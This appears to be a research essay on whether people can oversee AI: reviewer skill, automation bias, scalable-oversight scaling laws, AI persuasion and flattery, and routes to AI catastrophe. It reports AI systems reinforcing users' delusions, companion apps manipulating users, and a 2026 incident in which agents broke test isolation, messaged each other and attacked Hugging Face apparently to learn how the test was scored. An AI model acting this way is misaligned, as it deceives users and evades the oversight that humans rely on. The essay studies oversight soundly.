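An expert is a better check on AI only if they are better at telling right advice from wrong, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error but also reject all the good advice. Earlier research summarised in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) found that experts tend to discount AI advice even when it is better than their own judgement, while novices tend to follow even poor advice.

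*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* found this weakness in doctors examining patients' throats for early signs of cancer. In 16% of cases, the doctors disregarded a correct AI suggestion and reached the wrong diagnosis. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct diagnosis when the AI's suggestion was also correct.

The value of distrust depends on how much harm a missed error does. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong. A hypothetical expert rejects 60% of the wrong decisions and 6% of the right ones, while a novice rejects 20% and 2%. The expert misses 20 errors and blocks 57 good decisions, for a total of 77 mistakes. The novice misses 40 and blocks 19, for a total of 59. A company sorting holiday photographs should prefer the novice, who makes fewer mistakes overall. A hospital whose agent could delete patient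 records should prefer the expert, because blocking a correct deletion delays work by an hour, while allowing a wrong one could kill patients.

Rejecting correct information can be deadly, though. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

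### Can training make people better judges of AI?

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. On the easier images, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of cases, compared with 9.0% for the public.

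Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may explain the difference, though they say they can't prove it. The cadets' greater skill at the task may explain just as much. In the practice rounds, they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified only 52%, barely better than guessing between two options. Someone who is guessing has little reason to resist advice. The surveys were also three years apart, and the cadets earned a little course credit.

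The cadets did respond more sensibly than the public to information about reliability. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been tested extensively as when told that testing was still under way. The public reacted almost identically to both descriptions. An overseer who asks how well a system has been tested can base trust on something besides how confident the system sounds.

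In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its output, did not fully protect doctors from errors in AI recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes how 44 doctors who had completed the training diagnosed six written cases, with the option of consulting recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Doctors whose recommendations had no planted errors scored 85% on average, while those who got deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73%. The trial can't show whether the training helped, because all the doctors had taken it.

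### When a person makes the result worse

A reviewer can catch some errors and still make decisions worse overall. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone analyzed 106 experiments, comparing people working with AI to either the people or the AI alone, whichever did better. On average the combination did slightly worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, though it did better than people without AI.

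When people were better at the task than the AI, combining the two tended to beat either alone, but when the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the results worse. This makes sense because overruling a system helps only if the person can tell when it is wrong, and someone who is worse at the task will often misjudge that. People and AI together also did worse at making decisions than at creating content such as text.

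The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so they mostly predate the systems that people use now. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) repeats the contrast between decisions and creative work. In a later trial that Sánchez reviews, GPT-4 alone scored 92% on diagnostic reasoning, but doctors who could use it scored 76%, barely more than the 74% scored by doctors who couldn't.

In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI-supported screening found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard procedure, and cut radiologists' reading work by 44%. This shows that people and AI can work well together on a narrow task, but the trial didn't measure what the radiologists contributed, because no group had their scans read by AI alone.

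If the pattern holds, employers will have more reason to remove reviewers as AI overtakes people at ordinary tasks. But an average score usually counts all mistakes equally, while a reviewer is there mainly to catch the rare, serious ones. A reviewer who causes ten small delays and prevents one disastrous deletion may lower the average and still be worth employing. Most of these experiments can't measure that benefit because they include no rare, severe failures.

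### What airline pilots lost and kept

Airlines have the longest record of skilled people supervising automation. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation switched off. The pilots could mostly still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument. Casner and colleagues suggested that pilots may keep these mental skills only if they stay engaged while the automation flies.

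Hand-flying can suffer too. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, were less precise than short-haul pilots. Whether a pilot flew long-haul or short-haul predicted performance better than rank did.

The crash of Air France flight 447 shows what can happen when a crew suddenly has to take over. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Airbus A330 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The airspeed readings were wrong for only about a minute. A co-pilot pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed and lost speed. It then stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

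The French accident investigation bureau found that the co-pilots had received no training in flying manually at high altitude or in handling unreliable airspeed there. A stall warning sounded continuously for almost a minute, but the crew apparently never recognised the stall. The aircraft's design made the stall harder to recognise. At very low speeds the computers treated the readings as invalid and silenced the warning, so lowering the nose, the correct response, could set it off again. Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in cruise and landed safely. Better training might well have saved the flight, but so might a warning that behaved consistently.

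Regulators in Europe and the United States later required airlines to train pilots to prevent and recover from stalls. Simulator studies suggest that how pilots practise matters a great deal. In a 2013 study by Casner, Geven and Williams, 18 airline pilots responded well to emergencies presented as they were in training, but more slowly and less consistently when the same emergencies came as a surprise. In 2018 Landman and colleagues found that pilots who had practised with varied, unpredictable scenarios did better in a surprise test than those who had practised with predictable ones. Both studies tested small groups in simulators, and it is hard to confirm their findings from accident rates because aircraft and procedures improved over the same years.

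The same problem could affect the planted errors that Mitchell and colleagues recommend for AI reviewers. If the planted errors always look alike, reviewers may become very good at spotting them without getting better at spotting real ones.

### Overseeing a more capable system

A pilot's skills stay useful for decades because flying an airliner doesn't get much harder. AI systems keep improving, so an overseer whose skills don't decline can still become less able to catch the systems' errors.

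Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how oversight depends on this gap. They had AI models play four games in which one model acted as the overseer and another tried to defeat it. They then rated the models on the Elo scale, which chess players use to compare their strength:

chance that the overseer succeeds = 1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

*D* is the number of points by which the overseen system outranks the overseer at that game. If the two are equal, the overseer succeeds half the time. Each 400-point increase in *D* multiplies the odds against the overseer by ten.

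A model's strength at a game rises with its general ability only in a middle range. Below that range, the model can't play properly, and small improvements don't help. Above it, the model already plays as well as anyone can, so further ability adds nothing. If people follow the same pattern, training would help only those in the middle range. Even then, it would raise an overseer's chance of success most when the overseer and the AI system were closely matched, and hardly at all when the overseer was far behind.

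Engels and colleagues also examined a proposal for supervising a much stronger system in stages. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted and oversees the next. Every stage has to succeed, so the chances of success at each stage are multiplied together to give the overall chance. Engels and colleagues measured general ability on a leaderboard where a gap of 400 points means that users prefer the stronger model's answers about ten times out of eleven. With that gap between the first overseer and the final system, the overseers succeeded about 52% of the time in the most favourable game and far less often in the other three.

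The 52% doesn't predict how well human overseers would do, because no people took part and a game is much simpler than real oversight. The general pattern is more trustworthy. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites earlier research in which weaker language models could judge stronger ones in some conditions but failed when the gap in ability grew too large. This supports a moderate version of the sceptics' argument about superintelligence, in which human skill gradually loses value as systems improve.

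The results also suggest that task design matters as much as the overseer's ability. In the most favourable game, two models debated a question in front of a third. More capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no more successful against them. Where developers can choose how to check a system, they should look for methods in which greater ability helps the overseer but not the system being checked.

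### AI that helps the overseer

Debate is one of several methods that let AI do part of the checking. In a 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues, people answered questions about a story that they weren't allowed to read. Two AI models that had read it argued for different answers and supported them with quotations, which software checked against the text. People who judged the debates chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who answered without a debate.

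These judges didn't need to know the story, so debate can partly replace expertise in the subject. But they had to weigh the arguments against each other and see which quotations mattered. Debate also depends on the two systems remaining opponents and on at least one of them finding the flaw. A judge who knows the subject may notice something both debaters missed.

Doctors have also benefited from a second opinion from AI. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases using recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. In three cases, the recommendation contained deliberate and serious errors. Half of the doctors also learned how accurate ChatGPT usually was and, for each case, saw a traffic-light rating of the recommendation's accuracy from three other AI models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher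 than the rest.

The trial can't show how much of the gain came from the traffic light and how much from the general warning. The method may also work less well in a hospital, because the researchers planted the errors in one model's advice and the other three models had no particular reason to make the same mistakes. If all the models shared an error, the light would be green even though the advice was wrong. With AI assistance, oversight therefore needs fewer skilled people, but it still needs some to catch the errors that models share.

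### A trial of reviewers

No experiment has yet varied the reviewer's training and the system's ability together. A suitable trial could use programmers who review the work of coding agents. Researchers would randomly assign them to one of three groups:

- no extra training;
- a course on how AI agents fail, with varied and unpredictable examples;
- several weeks of doing the underlying work without AI.

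Half of each group would also have a second AI system to help them check. Everyone would review work from three agents: one weaker than a typical reviewer at the task, one about equal, and one much stronger. The errors would be real mistakes by the agents, and rare enough to resemble ordinary work, perhaps one in every 50 tasks. Researchers would measure how much faulty work and how much good work each group rejected, and how long the reviews took.

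If errors were rare, the trial would need many reviews. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of errors caught, each group would need to encounter nearly 400 errors from each agent. At one error in every 50 reviews, each group would have to do almost 20,000 reviews per agent, or about 500 for each of 40 reviewers. The actual number would be higher, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. Planting more errors would shorten the trial but would also make reviewers more suspicious than they are at work.

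The strongest agent's errors are harder to study, because the researchers may miss some of them too. They could use older tasks in which people later found faults, such as code that passed review but failed months afterwards.

The most important result would be how the benefit of training changed from one agent to the next. If trained reviewers caught ten percentage points more errors from all three agents, companies would have good reason to keep training them as AI improved. If the advantage disappeared with the strongest agent, companies would need to restrict such an agent in ways that didn't depend on a reviewer to stop it.

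## Can people resist persuasion by AI?

In most experiments on AI errors, the AI gives a wrong answer once and the person decides whether to accept it. A manipulative system could also argue, answer objections and try again. Researchers have tested how well people resist this mainly by trying to change their political opinions, which are easy to measure and fairly harmless to shift.

### How strong the persuasion is

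In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) asked 76,977 British adults to discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. Their agreement shifted by 9.4 points in the average condition, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift agreement by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed.

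Tailoring an AI's message to what it knows about a person, which many people fear, added less than half a point to its persuasive effect on average. The amount of information in the message mattered far more. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models simply told to be persuasive, but their claims were less accurate. In one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under the instruction to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims were probably a by-product and not the source of the extra persuasiveness, because telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

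The researchers also trained a model to predict which of several replies would be most persuasive. With its help, a small open model became at least as persuasive as an earlier version of GPT-4o. Safeguards at the largest AI companies therefore won't stop everyone who wants a persuasive chatbot.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against people who are good at persuasion. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they chose the issues everyone argued about. The table shows how far each group shifted people's agreement, compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and how much further AI shifted it.

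| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as a debater, it lost its lead over the coached debaters. Limiting the length and speed of a chatbot's replies might therefore be a useful defence, but it would also slow down honest explanations, and the slowed AI was still as persuasive as a very good debater.

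The effects faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers asked 2,782 participants for their opinions again. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to a level indistinguishable from zero. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. But these studies measured the effects of one or a few conversations, and many people talk to a chatbot every day. Nobody knows whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or increase it.

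### Who resists

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine et al., 2026) provides some of the best evidence on how much people differ in their susceptibility to AI persuasion. The researchers asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI argue for or against it. They measured how easily people changed their minds by estimating the gap between the effects of the two kinds of argument. The gap was 17.5 points for the least persuadable quarter of participants and 39.1 points for the most persuadable quarter.

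Education explained little of this difference, since more-educated people were only 1.6 points more resistant. Political views, religiosity and age made no reliable difference. But people who trusted AI one standard deviation more than average moved 5.4 points further, while frequent users were 4.2 points more resistant. Frequent users may have learned from experience how chatbots go wrong, or they may differ from other people in some way the researchers didn't measure.

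In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), an AI tried to get 274 Americans to donate to charity, hand over money for no good reason or choose a particular hotel. Education, self-rated expertise in AI and trust in AI did not predict who gave in. The sample was small enough to miss modest effects, so the result on trust doesn't contradict the larger study. But the result on expertise does suggest that feeling knowledgeable about AI isn't much protection.

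Knowing about the issue may help people resist a little. In the contest with expert humans, AI's lead was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. This is weak evidence because it compares AI with human persuaders. Knowledgeable people might resist AI better, or they might only be less impressed by its extra information.

There is less evidence that reasoning ability helps people resist. Fluid intelligence gave people some protection against the faulty chatbot in Shaw and Nave's experiments, but those used puzzles, which contain everything needed to check the answer. People can't work out whether an unfamiliar statistic about immigration is true by reasoning alone. In Hackenburg and colleagues' contest, AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, or roughly one every 23 seconds in a typical 14-minute conversation. Whether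 people felt the other side had lied was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05).

### Labels, warnings and training

Labeling a message as AI-written doesn't seem to help people resist it. In the experiment in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), messages shifted views of a policy by 9.74 points on average. Nearly 95% of the people who saw a label naming the author as AI or human believed it, yet the labels had no significant effect on how far their views shifted. Earlier results were mixed. According to *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), people in one experiment judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI. However, people may still be influenced by arguments they rate as weak.

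Warnings look more promising. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Just before a conversation with an AI, some participants read that people can instruct language models to persuade, and that the models may present information selectively. This warning reduced the change in attitudes by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 59%). Telling people which side the AI would argue for made no detectable difference.

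The size of the reduction is less certain than that interval suggests. When Orchinik and Rand averaged the results in points instead of percentages, the warnings reduced the shift by 2.1 points, about a quarter of the 8.4-point average shift without a warning. The two methods weight the topics differently. The study has not yet been peer reviewed, and participants answered immediately after the conversation. It also doesn't show whether a warning still works after someone has seen it many times.

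Fan and colleagues tested a longer lesson, a game in which people play the part of a language model being trained. Players then had 42% lower odds of giving in to the AI than people who had watched a video about AI history. If half of the video group gave in, about 37% of the players would have. The true reduction in odds could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 66%.

The best-known form of training is inoculation, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in 1961. Teachers show people a weak form of a manipulative argument or technique so that they recognise and resist a stronger one later. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) proposes applying this to AI by letting people experience AI's failures. It cites a 2010 analysis of many studies, which found that inoculation also protects against arguments the training did not cover.

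Roozenbeek and colleagues ran a campaign that showed 90-second inoculation videos to about 5.4 million YouTube users. They questioned some viewers within a day and reported in 2022 that the videos improved recognition of manipulation techniques by about 5%. Protection can wear off. In 2021, Maertens and colleagues found that the effect of an inoculation game lasted at least three months when they tested people regularly, but was no longer significant after two months when they did not. The tests may have worked as practice, so occasional reminders could help more than a longer initial course.

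Some training makes people doubt true claims as well as false ones. When Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed several experiments on inoculation games in 2023, they found that players had mostly become more likely to call any headline false, without getting better at telling true from false. In 2024, Hoes and colleagues found that fact-checks and media-literacy tips reduced belief in both false and true statements in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Orchinik and Rand's warning did not significantly lower general trust in AI, but they did not test it on an AI that was giving accurate information.

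Other researchers are developing software that watches a conversation and alerts the user to manipulation. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a trial in which each participant sees 28 chatbot messages, ten of which use a scripted manipulative technique. The researchers measure separately whether people notice the manipulative messages and whether they follow them. This matters because people can believe a label and still be persuaded. Alerts that rely on fact-checking would miss a chatbot that misleads people using only true statements.

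### Why people should stay persuadable

An overseer needs to be open to good evidence as well as able to resist persuasion, because someone who never changes their mind can't learn that they are wrong. If an AI agent gives the hospital engineer good evidence that her plan will destroy patient records, she should let it persuade her.

Experiments on conspiracy theories show that people can benefit from listening to AI. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that a short conversation with an AI reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth, and that the effect lasted at least two months. In later experiments, the AI persuaded people mainly with facts and evidence. The conversations also worked when people thought they were talking to a human expert, so they weren't simply deferring to a machine.

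AI can reduce belief in conspiracy theories even when few facts are available. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested this with people who already suspected a conspiracy, in the days after the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. Talking to an AI lowered their belief by about 7 points compared with a chat on another topic, and by about 6 compared with reading a list of known facts. After the Trump attack, when almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives, the AI relied less on evidence and more on asking questions and urging people not to draw conclusions yet.

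The evidence on whether this made people more careful later is mixed. Two months after the first attack on Trump, people who had talked to the AI about it had about half the odds of believing that someone would hide the truth about a second attack. But the conversations about Kirk had no significant effect on beliefs about a mass shooting soon afterwards.

The same openness also allows AI to persuade people of falsehoods. The table shows how much AI changed participants' belief in theories they were unsure about, as measured by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues.

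| AI system | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | up 13.6 points | down 12.1 points |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | up 11.9 points | down 12.9 points |
| GPT-4o under instructions to be truthful | up 4.6 points | down 11.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | up 23.2 points | down 17.1 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | up 16.1 points | down 25.3 points |
| Grok 4 | up 20.9 points | down 18.5 points |

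True claims had no consistent advantage over false ones unless someone had made the system favor truth. Telling the AI to be truthful removed most of the harm but little of the benefit. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories or argued against them, so belief fell by 14 points even when researchers had told the model to increase it. These safeguards don't require users to become more suspicious, but they depend on the developer. A propagandist could remove the instruction, and a misaligned system might ignore it.

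General resistance to persuasion can therefore help or harm people, depending on what they are resisting. Suppose an AI argues for eight true claims and two false ones, and each argument shifts the user's belief by 10 points. The user moves a net 60 points towards the truth, and training that halved every shift would cut this gain to 30. If eight of the ten claims were false, the same training would cut a 60-point move away from the truth to 30. A trial that tests only resistance to falsehoods can't measure the ability worth preserving, which is telling good arguments from bad ones.

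### Flattery and delusion

A chatbot can also distort someone's thinking without trying to persuade them. Ginis and Klein call agreeable chatbots "social engineering without intent" because they are endlessly patient and rarely challenge the user. A person with a mistaken suspicion can become more certain of it after discussing it with such a chatbot.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, they had AI models classify the conversations and summarise the patterns.

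| Pattern | Share of conversations | Roughly one in |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 0.076% | 1,300 |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted view | 0.048% | 2,100 |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 5,600 |
| Severe vulnerability in the user, such as an acute crisis | about 0.3% | 300 |

In some of the worst conversations, Claude treated coincidences and technical glitches as proof that relatives or intelligence services were persecuting the user. In others, it agreed that the user was a prophet or a god. Flattering agreement was a more common cause of distortion than invented information. Users most often sought this agreement and built on it, so the distortion usually grew as the conversation went on.

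These rates are low, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. The risk also varied by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of harm to the user's judgement, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to others, so a feedback loop like the one Mitchell and colleagues describe could also reward flattery. Among conversations that users rated, moderate and severe potential also seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though a change in who gives ratings could explain this.

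Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual harm are probably too low, because people who act on bad advice may never return to say so. But classification errors could make the rates too high. The model's severity ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but one level separates moderate from severe. If it wrongly marked one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severely distorting, those mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076% it marked that way. The study also cannot show how many people developed clinical delusions or whether Claude caused them, because the researchers saw only individual conversations.

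Some chatbots put pressure on users more directly. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined how companion apps responded when users said goodbye. On average, 37.4% of replies from five apps were emotionally manipulative, such as those suggesting that the user was leaving too soon or neglecting the chatbot. The rate among these apps ranged from 13.5% to 59%. A sixth app produced no such replies, so companies can evidently build companions that let people leave without manipulating them.

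### From an opinion to a dangerous act

People can change their answers in a survey without consequences, but an overseer who disables a safeguard may lose her job and harm other people. A system that can shift opinions by 13 points may therefore still fail to persuade her to disable it.

AI can influence some real actions. In the contest with expert humans, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website.

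The versions of AI that changed opinions most were different from those that got the most people to sign a petition. Giving people a lot of information about the issue worked well for changing opinions but was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 percentage points. Most of the effect on signing came from people who already supported the cause, whereas an AI would have to persuade a safety engineer to act against what she already believes.

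Costello, Pelrine and colleagues also found a gap between belief and willingness to act. In their last experiment, three of the four AI systems strengthened people's belief in conspiracy theories, but none of the three significantly increased the share who said they would post in favour of one. People may be more careful when their reputation is at stake. However, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which AI agents with hidden aims steered people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions, even when the agents weren't told which tactics to use.

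An overseer faced with a dangerous request is in a worse position than a voter for two reasons. Persuasion that fades within months may not decide an election a year away, but it only has to last a few seconds to get someone to approve a deletion. An AI that can contact many overseers also needs only one of them to give in. If each had a one-in-1,000 chance of giving in, the chance that at least one of 1,000 would is about 63%. Requiring two people to approve would cut the chance that a given request is approved to one in a million if they decided independently, but the reduction would be much smaller if the same AI could talk to both.

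### How to test a dangerous request safely

A trial could safely test whether people can resist persuasion by AI. Researchers would hire people to review an AI agent's work at a simulated company for several weeks. A written rule would forbid them from releasing a security key unless a second person had confirmed the request, and anyone who broke it would lose part of their bonus. At some point the agent would ask them for the key, which would be a dummy.

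Researchers would randomly assign reviewers to three groups. In the first, the agent would simply ask for the key. In the second, it would argue its case, with permission to mislead. In the third, a skilled human would do the arguing. In half of the cases in each group, the second person would actually have confirmed the request, and reviewers could find this out by checking the records. The main measure would be how much more often reviewers released the key when they should than when they shouldn't. Researchers could then repeat the trial with a warning on the screen, inoculation a month earlier, or an assistant that flags manipulation.

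Warning volunteers that an AI will try to manipulate them would make them harder to persuade, so they could instead agree, weeks earlier, to a study that might involve some deception. An ethics committee would need to rule out threats, the use of private information and attempts to create emotional dependence, and to exclude people in a mental health crisis. An independent monitor would watch the conversations and be able to stop them.

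Afterwards the researchers would explain the deception and correct every false claim. There is good evidence that such corrections work in the short term. In Costello, Pelrine and colleagues' first experiment, a corrective conversation lowered belief in the conspiracy theory by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. The researchers would check a month later whether the correction had lasted. They should also keep the full transcripts private, as the UK AI Security Institute did in the contest with expert humans, partly because people could use them to train more persuasive systems.

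With about 200 reviewers in each group, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 20% to 10% in the share who wrongly released the key. If only 2% did so without any defence, the trial would need about 2,300 per group to have the same chance of detecting a fall to 1%. Even a large trial would leave some doubt about real workplaces, where reviewers have more to lose than a bonus and might be more careful. But a real attacker could also use blackmail, or spend a year befriending them before making the request.

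## Do AI catastrophes depend on human decisions?

A reviewer who keeps her skills, spots a fault and resists pressure to approve can avert a catastrophe only if the people around her act on her judgement while their decision can still make a difference. The evidence on both conditions comes from past disasters, several incidents in 2026 and arguments about how people might lose power to AI.

### From one person's judgement to a group's decision

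On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made booster rockets for the space shuttle, advised against launching *Challenger* the next morning. They feared that cold weather would stiffen the rubber seals in the rockets' joints. NASA objected, Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, thought a real attack would involve far more and correctly told his superiors it was a false alarm. His superiors might have doubted the alert anyway, so nobody knows whether he prevented a war.

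Petrov and the engineers both reasoned well from incomplete evidence, but Petrov's superiors relied on his report, while the engineers' managers could discard their advice. The power to block the launch would have helped the engineers more than better reasoning. These cases show that people with good judgement also need the authority to act on it, although two famous examples can't establish how often organisations ignore such judgement.

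The same is true of public reasoning. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* proposes citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen people study an issue and recommend a policy. In 2017, an Irish assembly recommended liberalising the country's abortion law, and about two-thirds of voters agreed in a referendum the next year. The French government weakened or dropped many proposals from a citizens' convention on climate.

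Lahlou (2025), in *Mitigating Societal Cognitive Overload in the Age of AI*, argues that governments can't manage AI while information and complexity overwhelm the people in them. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* holds that most proposals for governing AI take society's ability to think for granted. Both ideas are plausible, but Lahlou doesn't measure whether less overloaded officials make better decisions about AI. People who are able to think well about AI may also still disagree. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two pioneers of modern AI, disagree so widely about its dangers that at least one of them must be badly wrong.

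### Where people could stop each route

The table sorts four proposed routes to disaster by the points at which somebody could intervene. The entries are judgements, not measurements.

| Route | Building or releasing a system | Granting access | Noticing misconduct | Responding afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone uses AI to make a biological weapon | A company can withhold the model | Firms that make DNA to order can refuse a customer | Company staff or police may spot the plan | Doctors can limit the spread |
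| A misaligned system of limited ability escapes | A company can delay it | Engineers can restrict its network access | Staff or victims may detect it | Staff can shut it down |
| A misaligned superintelligence seizes power | The best chance to stop it | Little use if it can hack or persuade its way in | Only before it learns to hide | Probably too late |
| People gradually lose influence to AI | No single release is decisive | Employers and officials make many small decisions | Hard while the economy is growing | Possible while people still have power |

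Every route to an AI catastrophe involves human decisions, but the people who make them differ from route to route. A few executives and legislators decide whether anyone builds a superintelligence, so protecting the general public's thinking would affect that route only indirectly, through elections and public pressure. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a gradual route in which widespread AI use pushes people out of paid work until they can't afford to live. It places most opportunities for prevention after AI systems are released, in how society adopts them and supports people who lose their jobs.

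### The checkpoints argument

Some people who doubt that AI will destroy humanity place great weight on these opportunities. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct their reasoning as the "checkpoints for intervention" argument:

1. A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints.
2. People would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, fully automate the economy, give it access to weapons of mass destruction and fail to shut it down.
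3. People have an opportunity to intervene at each checkpoint.
4. They can therefore prevent the threat by deciding well.

The psychologist Steven Pinker's version is "don't build one". Blake Richards and three other AI researchers argue that a superintelligence would want to preserve people because it would depend on them for energy and computer chips, much as people depend on plants for oxygen. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice the danger and turn the computers off. By 2023 he considered AI an existential risk, though mainly because of malicious use.

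Swoboda and colleagues argue that human checkpoints would not be a reliable safeguard once a superintelligence exists. Such a system could earn money on financial markets, break into military networks and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to switch it off. It might also run so much of the power grid that shutting it down would cause chaos. Most of this follows from defining a superintelligence as far better than people at nearly everything, so the argument applies less to weaker systems.

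AI's physical dependence on people is harder to dismiss. Until robots can repair power stations and make chips, an AI system that killed everyone would cut off its own supply of electricity and chips. It would have a reason to keep people alive, but not to obey them, since it could pay or deceive the workers it needed.

The checkpoint before a superintelligence exists is more promising, but it works only if people recognise a dangerous system and agree not to build it. Swoboda and colleagues note that new abilities can appear unexpectedly, and that researchers sometimes find plausible but misleading explanations of how a model works. They also note that no leading AI company joined the six-month pause that an open letter requested in 2023.

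Multiple checkpoints can provide less protection than they seem to if the same pressure weakens them all. Suppose a dangerous project has to pass four checkpoints, each with a 50% chance of stopping it. If the checkpoints fail independently, the project gets past all four about 6% of the time. If commercial pressure makes them succeed or fail together, it gets through 50% of the time.

### Decision points in the incidents of 2026

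During a test of their hacking ability in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

The agents did not have to persuade anyone, so nobody's resistance to manipulation could have stopped them. Checking every message and file for ten seconds each would have taken one person more than eight days without sleep. Human decisions mattered before the attack, when staff set up the test and its isolation, and again afterwards. OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, and moved to contain them. Better-prepared staff might have stopped the agents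 with stronger isolation or automatic alarms, but the incident doesn't show that people could contain a system that was trying to survive.

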